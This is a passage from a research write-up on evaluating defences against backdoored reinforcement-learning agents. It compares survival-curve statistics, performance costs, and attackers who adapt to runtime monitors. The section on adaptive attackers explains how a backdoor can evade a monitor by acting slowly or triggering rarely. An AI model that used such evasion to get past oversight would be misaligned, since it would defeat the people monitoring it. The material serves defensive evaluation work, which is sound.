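The violation rate likewise does not reflect the benefit of the delay. If an operator can stop the robot at step 50, the delaying defence eliminates all violations, while the other adds nothing to what the operator could already do. If the robot works unsupervised and a violation is equally bad whenever it occurs in the episode, the delaying defence is almost useless.

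### What a fair comparison needs

Each defence should face the same attack. For defences that work on finished policies, the tester can give each one copies of the same poisoned policies. For defences that change the training, the attackers should at least have the same poisoning ratio and access. The trigger schedule also has to match, because in Surround the benefit of fine-tuning depended heavily on how often the attacker used the trigger.

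A single trigger can cause lasting harm. Bharti and colleagues describe a simple task in which one false observation at the start makes the agent turn right instead of left, which earns it an immediate reward but permanently cuts it off from much larger rewards on the left. A defence that missed only the first trigger would fail completely in this task, but could look nearly perfect against an attack that needs the trigger on every step.

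A short horizon can make a defence that only delays violations appear to prevent them. If the tester in the earlier example had stopped every episode at step 250, the delaying defence would have pushed half of the violations past the end of the test, and both defences would have had a violation rate of 30%. The horizon also affects the ranking by restricted mean, where the defence that prevents late violations ranks higher only when the horizon is longer than 400 steps.

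Testers should also apply the defence to a clean agent, because some defences change how well an agent plays even without a backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* simulates several possible futures when it recognizes a trigger and chooses the action with the best predicted result. In a humanoid race with triggers, the backdoored agent won 34.7% of games without the defence and 53.3% with it. But a clean agent without the defence won only 47.0%, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the extra planning. Testing a clean agent with the same planning would show how much of the backdoor's damage remains.

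Tests of defences, like tests of attacks, require several separately trained policies. Bharti and colleagues used one backdoored policy per game, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one victim. That victim's trigger success rate rose from 69.7% to 71.7% between two of the later tests before falling again, so differences of a few percentage points may reflect chance variation in training.

The published result should include the survival curve for each defence and a test of whether the curves differ, usually the log-rank test. At every step where a violation occurs, this test compares the number of violations under each defence with the number expected if the hazard rates were equal, then adds up the differences across steps.

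This test can miss a delay. With 100 independent episodes per group, comparing the delaying defence with no defence gives a p-value of about 0.16, even though the defence delayed every violation by 100 steps. Both groups end with 60 violations, so the later violations in the defended group largely cancel the earlier violations in the undefended group. A test of the difference in restricted means gives a p-value of about 0.02. The tester should therefore choose the test before seeing the results, based on whether a delay would be useful. If the episodes come from only a few policies, either test must also account for the similarity between episodes from the same policy.

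The comparison also has to include how well the agent does its task. An agent that never moves would have a violation rate of zero and the longest possible restricted mean, because it would never hit a hazard. Guo and colleagues, who developed PNAct, put policies that can't accomplish the task in a separate category from safe and unsafe ones. Standing still can be safe in one task but harmful in another, such as Breakout, where it was the behaviour the attacker wanted.

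Some defences make the agent perform worse. In the tests for *Plan2Cleanse*, Neural Cleanse cut the backdoored agent's Breakout score from 22.9 to 8.2 without the trigger, and from 16.3 to 6.5 with it.

A defence that halves the robot's speed could double the number of steps before each collision without preventing any collisions. Reporting how many goals the robot reaches before its first violation would reveal this, because slowing the robot down would not change that number.

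*Plan2Cleanse* also tests the projection defence and *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which reconstructs the trigger and then removes the backdoor from the network. Each defence has exactly the same scores and spreads with and without the trigger. Projection could produce this result if it filtered out the trigger perfectly and the tests used the same random numbers. The result is harder to explain for BIRD, which doesn't filter the trigger patch out of the image. These scores are therefore weak evidence about how the two defences compare.

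### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence may do well in a test only because the attacker didn't know about it. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker choose each false reward based on the agent's earlier behaviour. AT-DPT's regret rose from 22.8 to 88.1, close to the undefended agent's 97.9, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Training the agent against adaptive attackers reduced its regret to 37.1, but raised it from 13.8 to 21.3 when there was no attack.

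Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard, their runtime monitor, against an attacker that knew the score it uses to spot unusual behaviour. The attacker taught the victim to respond to the trigger with slightly altered versions of its normal actions, chosen to keep the score normal, instead of making it fail as fast as possible. The backdoor didn't work until the poisoning rate exceeded 40%, compared with the usual 20%. Above that level, the attack became more effective, but the victim played noticeably worse without the trigger, and PolicyGuard's score rose well above normal when the trigger was present.

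They conclude that an attacker can't combine an effective backdoor with good normal play and a normal score. Their evidence comes from win rates in two games, so it doesn't rule out a slower backdoor, such as one that gradually steers a robot off course.

Suppose a robot has to drift 0.6 units sideways to hit a hazard. An attack that moves it 0.02 units per step needs 30 steps. If a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting the attack at each step, independently of earlier steps, the attack has about a 0.1% chance of going undetected. At 0.005 units per step, the attack needs 120 steps. If the smaller movements lower the chance of detection to 1% per step, the attack has a 30% chance of going undetected.

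The time to failure has quadrupled, which would normally count in the defence's favour, but the attacker has gained far more than it lost. A test with adaptive attackers should therefore report how many violations happen before any alarm, and when.

PolicyCleanse might have a similar weakness, because its search could miss a backdoor that did little harm in the first 50 steps. The search did find triggers less often when the backdoor made the victim stand still or move at random, and these behaviours made the victim lose less often than the fast-failing behaviour did.

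An attacker can also hide by using the trigger less. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network to decide when the SCAB attacker should use the trigger, with a penalty for each use. Such an attacker waits for moments when the trigger does the most damage. Violations could then come later in the episode but sooner after the trigger, so a defence might appear to improve the time to failure measured from the start of the episode while the time measured from the trigger gets worse.

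### Comparing defences across tasks

One could object that time to failure depends too much on the environment to rank defences in general. A triggered CartPole agent drops its pole in about 10 steps because of the physics, while a robot far from any hazard may take hundreds to reach one. A defence that delays failure by 50 steps would be a large improvement in CartPole but might be a minor one for the robot.

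Normalizing the times helps. Using restricted means, one could calculate how much of the time lost to the attack the defence recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{undefended}}{\text{standard} - \text{undefended}}$$

A value of 0 means the defence gains no time, and 1 means the poisoned agent lasts as long as the standard one. If the standard robot in the earlier example never commits a violation, the defence that delays violations recovers 26% of the lost time, and the defence that prevents late violations recovers 38%.

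These percentages still depend on the horizon. If the episodes lasted 1,000 steps with no further violations, the recoveries would be 11% and 45%. The single number also doesn't show that only the delaying defence gives an operator more time to react.

Publishing whole survival curves solves that problem, because readers can check the curve at whatever reaction time applies to them. Converting steps to seconds would make the curves easier to compare between robots that make decisions at different speeds. But neither step can produce a universal ranking if different defences work better in different tasks. In the tests for *Plan2Cleanse*, its planning method had a win rate of 53.3% in the humanoid race, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. With four-legged players, PolicyCleanse won 40.3% of games and the planning method won 31.3%.
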